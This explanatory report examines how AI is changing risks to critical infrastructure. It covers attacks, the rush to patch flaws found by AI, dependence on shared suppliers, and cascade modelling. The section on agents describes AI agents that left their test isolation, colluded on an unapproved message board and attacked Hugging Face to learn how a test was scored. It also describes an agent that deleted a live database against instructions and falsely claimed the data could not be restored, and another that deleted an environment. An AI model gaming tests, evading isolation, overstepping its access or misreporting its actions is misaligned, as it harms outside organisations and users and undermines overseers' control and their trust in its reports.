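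AI did a larger share of the work in a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to the law and policy site Just Security, Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, and that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, and the targets included chemical manufacturers, banks, technology companies and government agencies, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The group wanted information, and Anthropic reported no physical effect.

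Anthropic can see how customers use its model, so it has better evidence of AI use than a victim would. The percentage is harder to interpret, because choosing the targets may take a person only ten minutes but matter more than a thousand automated scans.

### Attacks with physical effects

On 26 and 27 July 2026 attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. The next day no city had asked residents to change how they used their water, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026). State officials gave few details but said they were helping utilities "restore operations safely", which suggests that some systems had stopped working normally.

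Later reports of boil-water notices seem to contradict this. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, writes that hackers affected the water pressure in some American towns and that officials issued the notices as a precaution. (When pressure drops, contaminated groundwater can seep into the pipes.) Sabin was writing four weeks later about attacks across the country and doesn't name the towns, so both accounts can be true if the notices came after 28 July or from other states.

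Neither ABC News nor Sabin gives any evidence that the Minnesota attackers used AI. The attackers may have had the same AI-written scripts, because Sabin reports that the type of device in the August advisory played a key role in the attacks on water systems. But the advisory describes reconnaissance, and a script written by a person can also attack 30 systems in two days. It also isn't certain who the attackers were. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reports only that suspicion has fallen on groups linked to Iran.

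Even less is public about the attack on a British power plant. The Telegraph reported that hackers backed by Iran broke in and the plant then shut down for four days, which did not affect the wider electricity supply. Sabin, who relays the report, adds that the kind of plant and the devices the hackers reached are still unknown. It is also unclear whether the hackers shut the plant down or the operators did so as a precaution. A precautionary shutdown would be much weaker evidence of the attackers' abilities. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin he has "medium confidence" that the same attacker was behind the British and American incidents, but he offered no evidence that this attacker used AI in Britain.

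The French supermarkets suffered the most visible damage. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers and started the defrost cycle, which warms the equipment to melt built-up ice. They lengthened the cycle from one hour to eight, which may have delayed the alarms, according to Antena 3's *Cum au fost atacate sute de frigidere din magazinele din Franța*. One shop owner thought the attack had begun at about 11 p.m. The cold room reached 50°C and set off a sprinkler, but nobody noticed until 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the storage area flooded.

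The attack hit at least 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and more than 100 Coopérative U shops, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack* reports that it also hit 80 Carrefour shops. Prosecutors confirmed fires at some sites. The head of Intermarché estimated the total damage in France at tens of millions of euros, according to Volný's *Hackeři zaútočili na supermarkety. Místo krádeže peněz zničili potraviny za miliony*. Across roughly 500 shops, that is an average of at least €40,000 per shop.

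The attackers could do this on such a scale because the shops used similar equipment. Once they had learned how one kind of controller works, they could repeat the attack in hundreds of places. Lee said at his briefing that until about 2021, electricity, water and oil systems differed so much between countries and industries that attackers had to design each destructive attack separately. The need for engineering knowledge has protected these sites, but as more of them use the same equipment, attackers have more reason to acquire that knowledge, with or without AI.

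Danfoss, which made many of the controllers, said most of the affected equipment was old and no longer received security updates. The security company Claroty had disclosed flaws in a Danfoss system on 9 August, two months earlier, and had found thousands of similar controllers open to the internet. Investigators have not confirmed that the attackers used those flaws, and have since started looking at equipment from Copeland and Dixell too. These accounts contain no evidence that the attackers used AI to turn Claroty's findings into working code, although models are good at such tasks.

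Other countries took the attack as a warning. Britain's cyber agency later secured tens of thousands of fridges and freezers, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* mentions reports in November of a second wave of suspected attacks in several European countries.

The intruder at the Israeli food plant knew more about refrigeration. Help Net Security reports that the intruder switched certain valves to manual control and fixed them open, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. The replacements didn't match the originals, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. Profero, which handled the response, attributes the attack to a group directed by the Iranian state. The attack used engineering knowledge that most attackers lack and that could have come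 from either an AI model or a refrigeration engineer.

| Case | Reached | Physical effect | Evidence of AI | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican water utility, January 2026 | Office network | None | AI-written scripts; OpenAI's confirmation | Dragos, OpenAI |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | Exposed controllers | None reported | Statement by US agencies | NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA |
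| Spying campaign, disclosed November 2025 | A handful of about 30 targets | None reported | Use of Anthropic's own model | Anthropic |
| US water systems, summer 2026 | Water systems in Minnesota and elsewhere | Pressure changes in some towns | Indirect | ABC News, Sabin |
| British power plant, summer 2026 | Unknown | Four-day shutdown | None reported | The Telegraph, through Sabin |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Refrigeration controllers | Spoiled food, fires | None reported | Retailers, prosecutors |
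| Israeli food plant, 2026 | Refrigeration controller | Destroyed compressors | None reported | Profero, through Help Net Security |

The AI column may have gaps partly because victims usually can't tell whether an attacker used AI. A utility that has been attacked can recover the commands its controllers received, but a command looks the same whether a person or a model wrote the script that sent it. AI use was identified in Monterrey because investigators had the attacker's files, and in the spying campaign because the company that ran the model reported the attack. Victims rarely have either kind of evidence. We can therefore conclude little from the lack of evidence in Minnesota and France about whether those attackers used AI, and it isn't a reason to assume that they did.

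### Ukraine in 2015 and Colonial Pipeline in 2021

Two attacks from before the current generation of AI models were more serious than anything in the table, at least by the number of people affected. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control screens of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring most of the power within about six hours. The attackers had prepared for months. Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești* reports that experts tie them to Russian military intelligence. It also describes a 2017 attack on the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant. That attack could have caused a major accident, but the malware unexpectedly shut the plant down.

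The attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 took far less skill. Colonial carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company's chief executive later told the US Senate that the criminals got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. They locked up office computers with ransomware. There was no sign that they had reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down for about five days as a precaution, and filling stations across the south-east ran out of fuel. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

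The attacks in Ukraine suggest that damaging a grid takes a skilled team and that people can repair it quickly by hand. The Colonial attack is more worrying because an attacker can skip most of the steps in the previous section, from understanding the process to defeating the safety systems, if the operator switches off its own plant because it no longer trusts its computers. In tests, AI models can already take over weakly defended office networks, so an attack like the one on Colonial seems the most likely way for AI to cause a serious outage soon.

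### What the extortion figures show

Criminals who want money attack far more often than states that want to cause damage, so their attacks are a better place to look for a general effect of AI. Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group, tracks extortion attacks, in which hackers steal data to sell it or demand a ransom. It counted about 1,500 in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Antena 3's summary of a Financial Times article. Some of the attackers may have used AI tools, but Orange found no case in which AI ran the attack.

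The 2026 figure is only slightly above the earlier trend. It works out at about 830 attacks a month, 41% more than in 2025, while the count grew by an average of 36% a year between 2020 and 2025. Most of that earlier growth came from an increase in the number of active gangs, from 33 to 114. Attacks per gang rose much less, from about 45 a year to 62. If AI were making each criminal vastly more productive, we would expect a large rise in attacks per gang, but we can't check this for 2026 because there is no gang count yet.

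Orange found no AI-run attacks among 7,500, but how strongly this suggests that they are rare depends on how many it could recognise. If it could recognise every one, the true share is very probably below 1 in 2,500. If it could recognise only one in ten, that limit rises to 1 in 250. It is hard to tell which is closer to the truth, because an attack run by AI may look from outside like one run by a competent criminal. The count covers only extortion, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's account of a spying campaign in which Claude did most of the work.

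Criminals also have little reason to change their methods. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry virus in 2017, said in the same article that hackers mostly use tools like ChatGPT for phishing, or tricking people into giving away their passwords. He argued that attackers won't spend money developing attacks on unknown software flaws if phishing gets them in for free. He made an exception for the most capable states, which he suspects of stockpiling advanced attacks for later. If he is right, the record of past attacks understates what those states could do.

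### Swarms of agents, or better-equipped attackers

According to Antena 3's summary of a 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, he warned that a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long series of actions on their own) might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

Lee thinks the danger is real but that Amodei has put it in the wrong place. As Adevărul reports, he agrees that people will die, but for other reasons, and is one of many security specialists who think that talk of autonomous AI catastrophes distracts from attacks that people are already making with AI. His argument is roughly this:

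1. Industrial systems are badly protected, because attacking them used to be too difficult for almost everyone.
2. Language models can now read equipment manuals and study past industrial accidents, which supplies much of the missing knowledge.
3. Groups that attacked Ukraine's grid have years of data from their operations. With that data in a model, they could attack more places and do more damage.
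4. Skills that once belonged to intelligence services and armed forces are reaching criminals and middlemen.

The Monterrey attack supports the second step, because Claude read the manufacturer's documentation on behalf of an attacker who had not set out to attack industrial equipment. It only partly supports the fourth, because the attacker failed. The third is plausible, but there is no public evidence that any group has done it. Lee also has a commercial interest in his forecast, because he runs a company that sells protection against these attacks. Still, his forecast requires only that people who already want to do harm get better at it, while Amodei's also requires agents that can spread, coordinate and resist removal without people directing them.

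The Orange count stops in September 2026 and Amodei was writing about the following year, so the count doesn't refute him. Disconnecting pumps from the internet helps protect a water company against both kinds of attacker, so the disagreement matters less to the company.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's NCSC, takes a position between the two. The worst case he considers reasonable is an attack that uses some AI and accidentally escapes its makers' control, like a faster version of the WannaCry or NotPetya malware. In 2017, WannaCry infected computers in more than 150 countries, and NotPetya spread worldwide from its first targets in Ukraine, causing about $10 billion of damage.

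Sceptics use the same figure to argue the opposite. In October 2025 John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that NotPetya may have been the most expensive cyberattack ever, and that even very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. He concluded that, overall, cyberattacks had not done that much damage. That is still true of the attacks of 2026. But past damage is a good guide to future damage only if whatever limited it stays in place. Halstead also thought that attacks on critical infrastructure would be beyond the AI models of the time, and the tests described in the previous section have considerably weakened that part of his case.

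### The outlook to 2028

The NCSC has made forecasts that are narrow enough to check. In 2025 it wrote that AI tools would "highly likely" give more states and other groups the ability to break into networks. On the scale British intelligence assessments use, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%.

In June 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, made the forecast more specific. He said it was highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known flaws in old technology in Britain's critical infrastructure, as quoted in ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. In November the agency's annual report said it was also highly likely that by 2028 criminals would use AI-powered malware in ransomware attacks on infrastructure such as power stations, airports and hospitals. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of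 AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* adds that the report expects Russia and China to use AI routinely in their cyber operations.

These predictions are more modest than they sound. One attack on a hospital's office computers with ransomware that relies on AI would make the November forecast true, even if the hospital lost no equipment and restored its files the same day. The NCSC gave no probability for a blackout or a loss of water supply.

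Horne's reasoning may be more useful than the probabilities. He said the danger comes from weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long", which AI now lets attackers find and exploit on a once unimaginable scale. There is good evidence that AI can find long-standing weaknesses. In August American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, that had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. The NCSC has since sent British organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about PHP flaws. There is much less evidence that attackers are exploiting weaknesses on that scale, and Antena 3's summary notes few signs of ordinary hackers using AI to exploit unknown flaws widely.

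The French supermarkets' equipment fits Horne's description of neglected technology almost exactly, including the controllers that no longer received updates. If attackers did the same to a British utility, the NCSC might be unable to tell whether its forecast had come true. It would need the attackers' files, as in Monterrey, or help from the company that ran the model. No company could provide that help if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

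## Rushed patches, AI agents and shared suppliers as causes of disruption

Essential services also fail without being attacked. Over six days in November 2026, Microsoft's e-mail service stopped working in dozens of countries, US air traffic control halted departures nationwide, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, became unreliable. US officials found no sign of a cyberattack and suggested that organisations were breaking their own systems by rushing to repair flaws that AI was helping people find. The evidence for this explanation is fairly good for the NSA failure and poor for the other two.

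AI can also disrupt a service more directly, when an agent does something nobody asked for, or when many organisations depend on one model or cloud company and it fails.

### More flaws than anyone can safely repair

When a software company learns of a security flaw, it publishes a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. But attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

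In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because the model was too good at finding flaws and the company wanted time to build stronger protections. Antena 3 reports that organisations are now discovering errors faster than their IT systems can handle the repairs.

Microsoft publishes most of its patches on one day each month. Its November release fixed 1,235 flaws, the fourth monthly record of the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*. Other counts differ because analysts include different products. Kovacs (2026), in *Exploited Outlook Zero-Day Among 1,094 Flaws Patched by Microsoft*, leaves out some flaws that Lambert includes in the total of 1,240 given in *For November, Patch Tuesday means a to-do list that starts with Outlook*. SAP, whose software many large companies use for their accounts, released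 its largest batch of patches ever on the same day. These counts don't separate out the flaws that AI found.

In November, an IT department that patched the flaws with the highest severity ratings first would have delayed fixing the one that attackers were already exploiting. Microsoft rated 66 of the flaws critical, but the exploited one, in Outlook, was rated only "moderate".

A patch may clash with something the software company never tested and cause an outage. An operator can install it at once and take that risk, or test it first and leave the flaw open in the meantime. Infosecurity Magazine cites a Moody's finding that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting.

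AI changes whether it is more sensible to install a security patch immediately or test it first. Suppose, as an invented example, that an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage, and two weeks of testing cuts this to 0.5%. During testing, attackers have a 0.1% chance each day of getting in through the unpatched flaw. Suppose also that an outage and a break-in do equal harm.

| Invented case | Install at once | Test for 14 days first |
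|---|---|---|
| Break-in risk of 0.1% a day | 2% | 0.5% + 1.4% = 1.9% |
| AI triples the break-in risk to 0.3% a day | 2% | 0.5% + 4.2% = 4.7% |

The operator should test the patch before installing it in the first case, though only by a narrow margin, and install it at once in the second. Its total risk barely changes between the two cases, from 1.9% to 2%, but its risk of an outage caused by the patch rises fourfold, from 0.5% to 2%. So we should expect more outages from patches even if every operator behaves sensibly, and some of those outages will result from installing patches quickly enough to prevent break-ins.

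A compromise is to install the patch on a few machines first, then on the rest if nothing goes wrong. This catches faults that appear quickly.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The best-known failure of this kind, the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, did not involve AI. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, and it regularly sends out small files that describe new attacks. One of these files made the software check a 21st piece of data when the software had supplied only 20. The software read past the end of the data, and Windows crashed.

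CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But they belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Many of the computers could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

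CrowdStrike sent the file to all its customers at once because a defence against a new attack is most useful on the first day. Even customers who staged their other updates could not stage this one. The company has since introduced gradual release and given customers more control over timing. If AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack, security companies will be under more pressure to skip gradual release.

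### What caused the outages of November 2026

Rediff's *Microsoft, FAA, bank outages unrelated, no hostile actor involved* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, as saying "with confidence" that many institutions were patching because people had identified vulnerabilities, and that this had interrupted services. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked the patching more firmly to AI. In WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*, he says that AI finds flaws across so many systems that organisations have to patch them "often all at once". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no evidence that the outages were related, but accepted that the rush to patch may be contributing, according to the New York Times as quoted in Political Wire's *Rush to Secure Systems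 May Be Causing Failures* (2026).

Antena 3's summary of the Financial Times presents these remarks as a definite claim that hurried updates caused all three outages. The people who ran the systems have given other explanations for two of the outages.

The Microsoft 365 outage on 12 November hit 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). In July, Microsoft had changed its gateway servers, which connect users to their mailboxes. The change contained a defect that could freeze a server under heavy load. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and less powerful machines, and the defect was worse on newer machines.

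Nothing happened for more than three months, until three ordinary conditions coincided, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026): some servers were down for planned maintenance, traffic from Teams had moved onto the e-mail gateways, and American users were at their busiest. As servers froze, the system automatically sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then froze too. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that more than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours. Engineers could not simply undo a change that was months old, and waiting traffic overloaded each server they revived. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours.

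No account of the July change describes it as an urgent security repair, although July was also a record month for Microsoft's patches, at a time when AI was finding many flaws. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* reports that the change went out gradually over several weeks. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* adds that Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes.

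The air traffic control disruption on 13 November happened while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was replacing old telecommunications equipment. A technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried to install a router at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and given up. He tried again on 13 November, not knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and eventually "forced it through", FAA chief Bryan Bedford told Congress. According to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, this flooded a backup copper line with signals, which spread through the network.

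Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the FAA stopped all departures for more than four hours as a precaution. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*, though the stop did not cause all of the cancellations.

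L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, and the FAA still calls its own analysis preliminary. They disagree about who was at fault, but in both accounts the router was part of a long-planned modernisation, not a repair to a newly discovered flaw. The technician may well have been in a hurry, but there is no sign that AI was the reason.

The officials' explanation for the NSA outage of 17 November holds up. Clayton said that the agency had been patching flaws in the web programming language PHP and that some systems did not come back up afterwards, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage*. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites a person familiar with the outage who independently confirmed this. The agency staggered its employees' arrivals and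 then closed its headquarters to most of them, but said that its essential work continued.

Even in this case, the evidence is incomplete. Researchers used AI models to find old PHP flaws in August, but Matishak reports that it is still unknown whether AI or a person found the flaw the NSA was repairing. The network may also have had problems already. An earlier article, *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026), quotes another person who said it had been unstable for weeks.

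| Outage | What set it off | Link to AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Defect in a July change, exposed by heavy load | None known; Microsoft rules out AI tools |
| Air traffic control | Faulty router installation during modernisation | None known |
| NSA | Patches for PHP flaws | Plausible; origin of the flaw unknown |

IBTimes UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* reports that JPMorgan Chase customers also struggled to complete payments on 16 November, and that the bank blamed a software bug. Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer found it "too coincidental" that so many failures came within a few days, and asked for a team of intelligence officers to challenge the official account. It is reasonable to investigate his suspicion, but large organisations change their systems constantly, and people who have just seen two big outages notice a third they would otherwise have ignored.

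Part of the confusion probably arises because Clayton conflates patches with upgrades. Both involve taking a system down and bringing it back up, and both can go wrong, but only patches have much to do with how fast AI finds flaws.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

The clearest case of AI agents doing serious unrequested damage began during a cyber evaluation that OpenAI was running in July 2026. The test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR later found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to METR, the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

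Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. This delay is worrying because it suggests that developers may not be able to stop such an incident as it happens.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that agents can attack an outside organisation without a person choosing the target. Hugging Face is not a power company, so the break-in is not evidence that agents would have interrupted anyone's electricity. If the information they were after had been on a hospital's servers, the barriers would have been the hospital's own defences.

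Outages caused by agents with legitimate access have been much smaller. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to make no changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored.

The Financial Times reported a larger example in February 2026. In December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem in its cloud business. Kiro's solution was to delete the environment it was working on and rebuild it, and a tool that customers use to track their costs was unavailable for 13 hours. Amazon blamed human error, saying an engineer had more access than he should have had, and said the outage affected one service in one part of China.

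Amazon has a point, but broad access is dangerous mainly when something may use it unexpectedly, and companies give agents access because it makes them more useful. As models improve, they will probably make fewer mistakes per task, but companies will also trust them with more important systems, so the total damage could still rise.

People now quickly suspect AI when infrastructure fails. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that the FAA had recently begun introducing an AI tool called SMART, and that the tool's maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied on the day of the ground stop that its product was involved. The router explanation supports the denial.

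### Many services, few suppliers

An outage at a bank that runs its own computers affects only that bank, but an outage at Amazon, Microsoft or Google can disrupt several competing banks at once if they rent computers from the same company.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten banks each depend on an AI model that has a 1% chance of failing on any day. Over 1,000 days, we would expect about 100 bank-days of outage (one bank down for one day), whether the banks use ten independent models or share one. With independent models, the outages fall on about 96 separate days, nearly always with a single bank down, so customers can use another bank. With a shared model, all ten banks are down together on about ten days, and customers can't switch to another of them.

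Sharing a supplier can still be the better choice. Large cloud companies have more engineers and spare equipment than most of their customers, so they may fail much less often than a bank's own systems would. But when they do fail, they can disrupt many customers at once. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the automatic system that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases disrupted thousands of services, including the British tax authority's website and several banks.

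The Microsoft outage was similar in kind. It interrupted e-mail and online crime reporting at some British police forces, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. It also caused errors in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for reading a customer's Microsoft mail.

Financial regulators have thought more than most about dependence on shared suppliers, partly because banks must tell them which suppliers they use. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024 and found that the top three suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers named and 44% of the model providers. The figure for models had been 18% two years earlier.

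In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, described two dangers. The first is that firms come to rely on a supplier they can't quickly replace, so its failure interrupts services such as payments. The second can arise even when every system is working properly. If many trading firms use similar models trained on similar data, they may all sell the same asset at once. The price then falls, which can trigger more selling by the models.

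The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the G20 countries, returned to the subject in October 2025, pointing to heavy dependence on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and pre-trained models. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring this dependence and lacked data. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for regulators to run AI-specific stress tests. It also complained that the government had not yet used its powers to put any critical technology supplier under financial regulators' supervision.

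It is hard to predict how much firms would act alike. Two banks may buy the same model but give it different data and instructions, and a person may check its advice. In the 2024 survey, only 2% of firms' uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. That is a good reason to doubt that AI could have caused a market crash in 2024, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could cause one now, because agents have improved a great deal since then and firms have more to gain by letting them act alone.

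### Which of these faults the legal definition covers

The AI Act's definition covers only risks specific to the most capable models, so a rough test is whether the same failure could have happened with a much weaker model or with no model at all.

The CrowdStrike crash, the Microsoft outage, the FAA's router problem and Amazon's database fault all fail this test because ordinary software and equipment caused them, though they seriously disrupted critical sectors. The Kiro and Replit cases are less obvious, but a badly written script with the same access could also have deleted a database, and the best remedy in either case is to limit access. But a weak model could not have planned and carried out an attack like the Hugging Face break-in, however much freedom its developer gave it.

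Outages caused by patching are hard to classify. Finding flaws that experts have missed for ten years takes a very capable model, so the discoveries meet the first condition. But the operator's repair causes the outage, several steps removed from anything the model did, and it isn't clear that the Act's wording covers such an indirect link. A regulator who counted these outages against the model would also have to credit it for the break-ins that the repairs prevented.

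Whether a shared supplier's failure fits the Act's idea of systemic risk depends on what fails. A power cut in a data centre stops a frontier model and a payroll program alike, so cloud rules suit it better than AI rules. A mistake built into one widely used model would be closer to what the Act was written to address, since thousands of products could repeat it on the same day. But the mistake might have little to do with how capable the model is. The classification would then depend on whether reach alone is enough, a point on which article 3(65) and recital 111 differ.

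## How a failure in one sector spreads to others

A water company needs electricity for its pumps, many power stations need water for cooling, and a hospital needs both. An attack or a bad update that stops one of them can therefore hurt people who have no dealings with the organisation that failed. Regulators worry about this because it limits how well any one organisation can protect itself. A hospital with well-maintained computers may still have to turn patients away because a pumping station has no power.

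The concern that failures will spread between sectors comes partly from finance. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) explains that financial regulators use "systemic risk" for failures that spread through the links between institutions, as in the 2008 crisis. The AI Act extends the term to include harms from AI's interaction with society as a whole, but the older meaning still fits power, water and hospitals well. The OECD adds that cascading failures between such services sometimes cross national borders, where no single government is responsible for stopping them.

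### The inoperability input-output model

The economist Wassily Leontief won a Nobel Prize in 1973 for a method of calculating how a change in one industry affects all the others. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted it to infrastructure. Their model measures each sector's inoperability, the share of its normal function that it has lost, from 0 (working normally) to 1 (complete failure). The core of it is one equation:

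q = A∗q + c

Here q is the list of losses, one for each sector, and c is the first shock, before anything spreads. A∗ is a table of dependencies. An entry of 0.4 for water's dependence on power means that a total loss of power would cost the water company 40% of its output. The losses q appear on both sides because each sector's loss depends on the losses of the others. Solving for q gives:

q = (I − A∗)⁻¹c

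where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1 in matrix arithmetic.

Take an invented example with three sectors. Something knocks out 20% of the power supply. Power depends on water by 0.1, water depends on power by 0.4, and hospitals depend on power by 0.5 and on water by 0.3. So:

- power loss = 0.20 + 0.1 × water loss
- water loss = 0.4 × power loss
- hospital loss = 0.5 × power loss + 0.3 × water loss

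We can follow the failure round by round, feeding each round's losses into the next.

| Round | Power | Water | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shock | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| 2 | 20.8% | 8% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 20.8% | 8.3% | 12.8% |
| Settled | 20.8% | 8.3% | 12.9% |

Hospitals lose 12.9% of their function without being attacked themselves. About a fifth of that loss comes through the water supply, so a hospital manager who checked only the electricity would miss that part.

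The losses settle quickly because power and water depend on each other only weakly. The product of the two dependencies is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the feedback multiplies the original power loss by 1/(1 − 0.04), or about 1.04. If both dependencies were 0.7, the factor would be almost 2, and power would lose 39% instead of 20.8%. If both were 0.9, the equation would give an impossible power loss of 105%, so the model breaks down when dependencies are this strong, which is also when a chain reaction would be most alarming.

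An attacker could also hit two sectors at once. If power and water each lose 20% in the first shock, hospitals end up losing 20.2%.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation is linear, so doubling the shock doubles every loss. Haimes and Jiang treated the linear version as a first approximation. A hospital has backup generators, so a two-hour power cut may do it almost no harm, and the model would overstate the damage. If the cut outlasts the fuel, the hospital may have to move its intensive care patients within hours, and the model could badly understate the damage.

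The basic model also leaves out time, so it can't show that a water tower keeps the taps running for a while after the pumps stop, or that the order in which crews make repairs matters. It can't represent manual workarounds either, such as a nurse writing prescriptions on paper or an engineer closing a breaker by hand, as the staff of the Ukrainian distributors did in 2015. Later versions fill some of these gaps. *Modeling interdependencies of critical infrastructures after hurricane Sandy* (Cimellaro, Crupi and colleagues, 2019) uses a version that follows recovery over time to study New York's utilities after the 2012 storm. *Dynamic inoperability input-output modeling of a system of systems* (Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio) allows a power grid or water network to be partly working.

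The dependencies are harder to get right. Researchers usually estimate them from what industries buy from each other, because governments publish those figures. But spending can understate dependence, since a hospital can't operate without water even though its water bill is a tiny part of its budget. The version that Cimellaro and colleagues used is even less suited to physical outages, because it measures how much production falls when customers stop buying. It can show hospital closures reducing a power company's sales, but not a power failure forcing hospitals to close.

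Economists have criticised the model on other grounds. Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model*, consider it a straightforward application of Leontief's model, though a potentially very relevant one. Oosterhaven (2017), in *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model*, argues that it ignores most of the gains a disaster brings to some firms, such as competitors who pick up the orders, and tends to overestimate the losses it counts. He concludes that governments can't even use it to decide which industries to help first. The example above still shows well how an indirect loss arises, but published forecasts based on such a model deserve suspicion, particularly those that give the total to the nearest billion.

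### How far real failures spread

A mostly Dutch group of researchers studied past failures directly. *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009) analysed the European cases in a database of more than 2,375 serious incidents reported by news media worldwide. It found that fewer sectors set off cascades than many models suggest, and that the reports hardly ever described two sectors worsening each other's failures. *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) found that cascades were not rare, but that they followed a few one-way paths, mainly from energy and telecommunications, and that most stopped quickly.

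In the model's terms, the feedback loops are weak or absent. In the invented example, removing the power company's dependence on water lowers the hospitals' loss only from 12.9% to 12.4%, so nearly all the damage comes from the one-way links.

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known argument for expecting worse. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he looked at the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and similar disasters and identified two properties that made them hard to prevent. The systems were complex, meaning that their parts could affect each other in ways the designers hadn't foreseen and the operators couldn't see at the time. They were also tightly coupled, meaning that one event followed another too fast, and with too little slack, for anyone to step in. Perrow thought that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its staff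 are. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is one more part that can interact with the rest. Microsoft's outage of November 2026 looks a lot like this, since the automatic transfer of traffic away from frozen servers froze the others.

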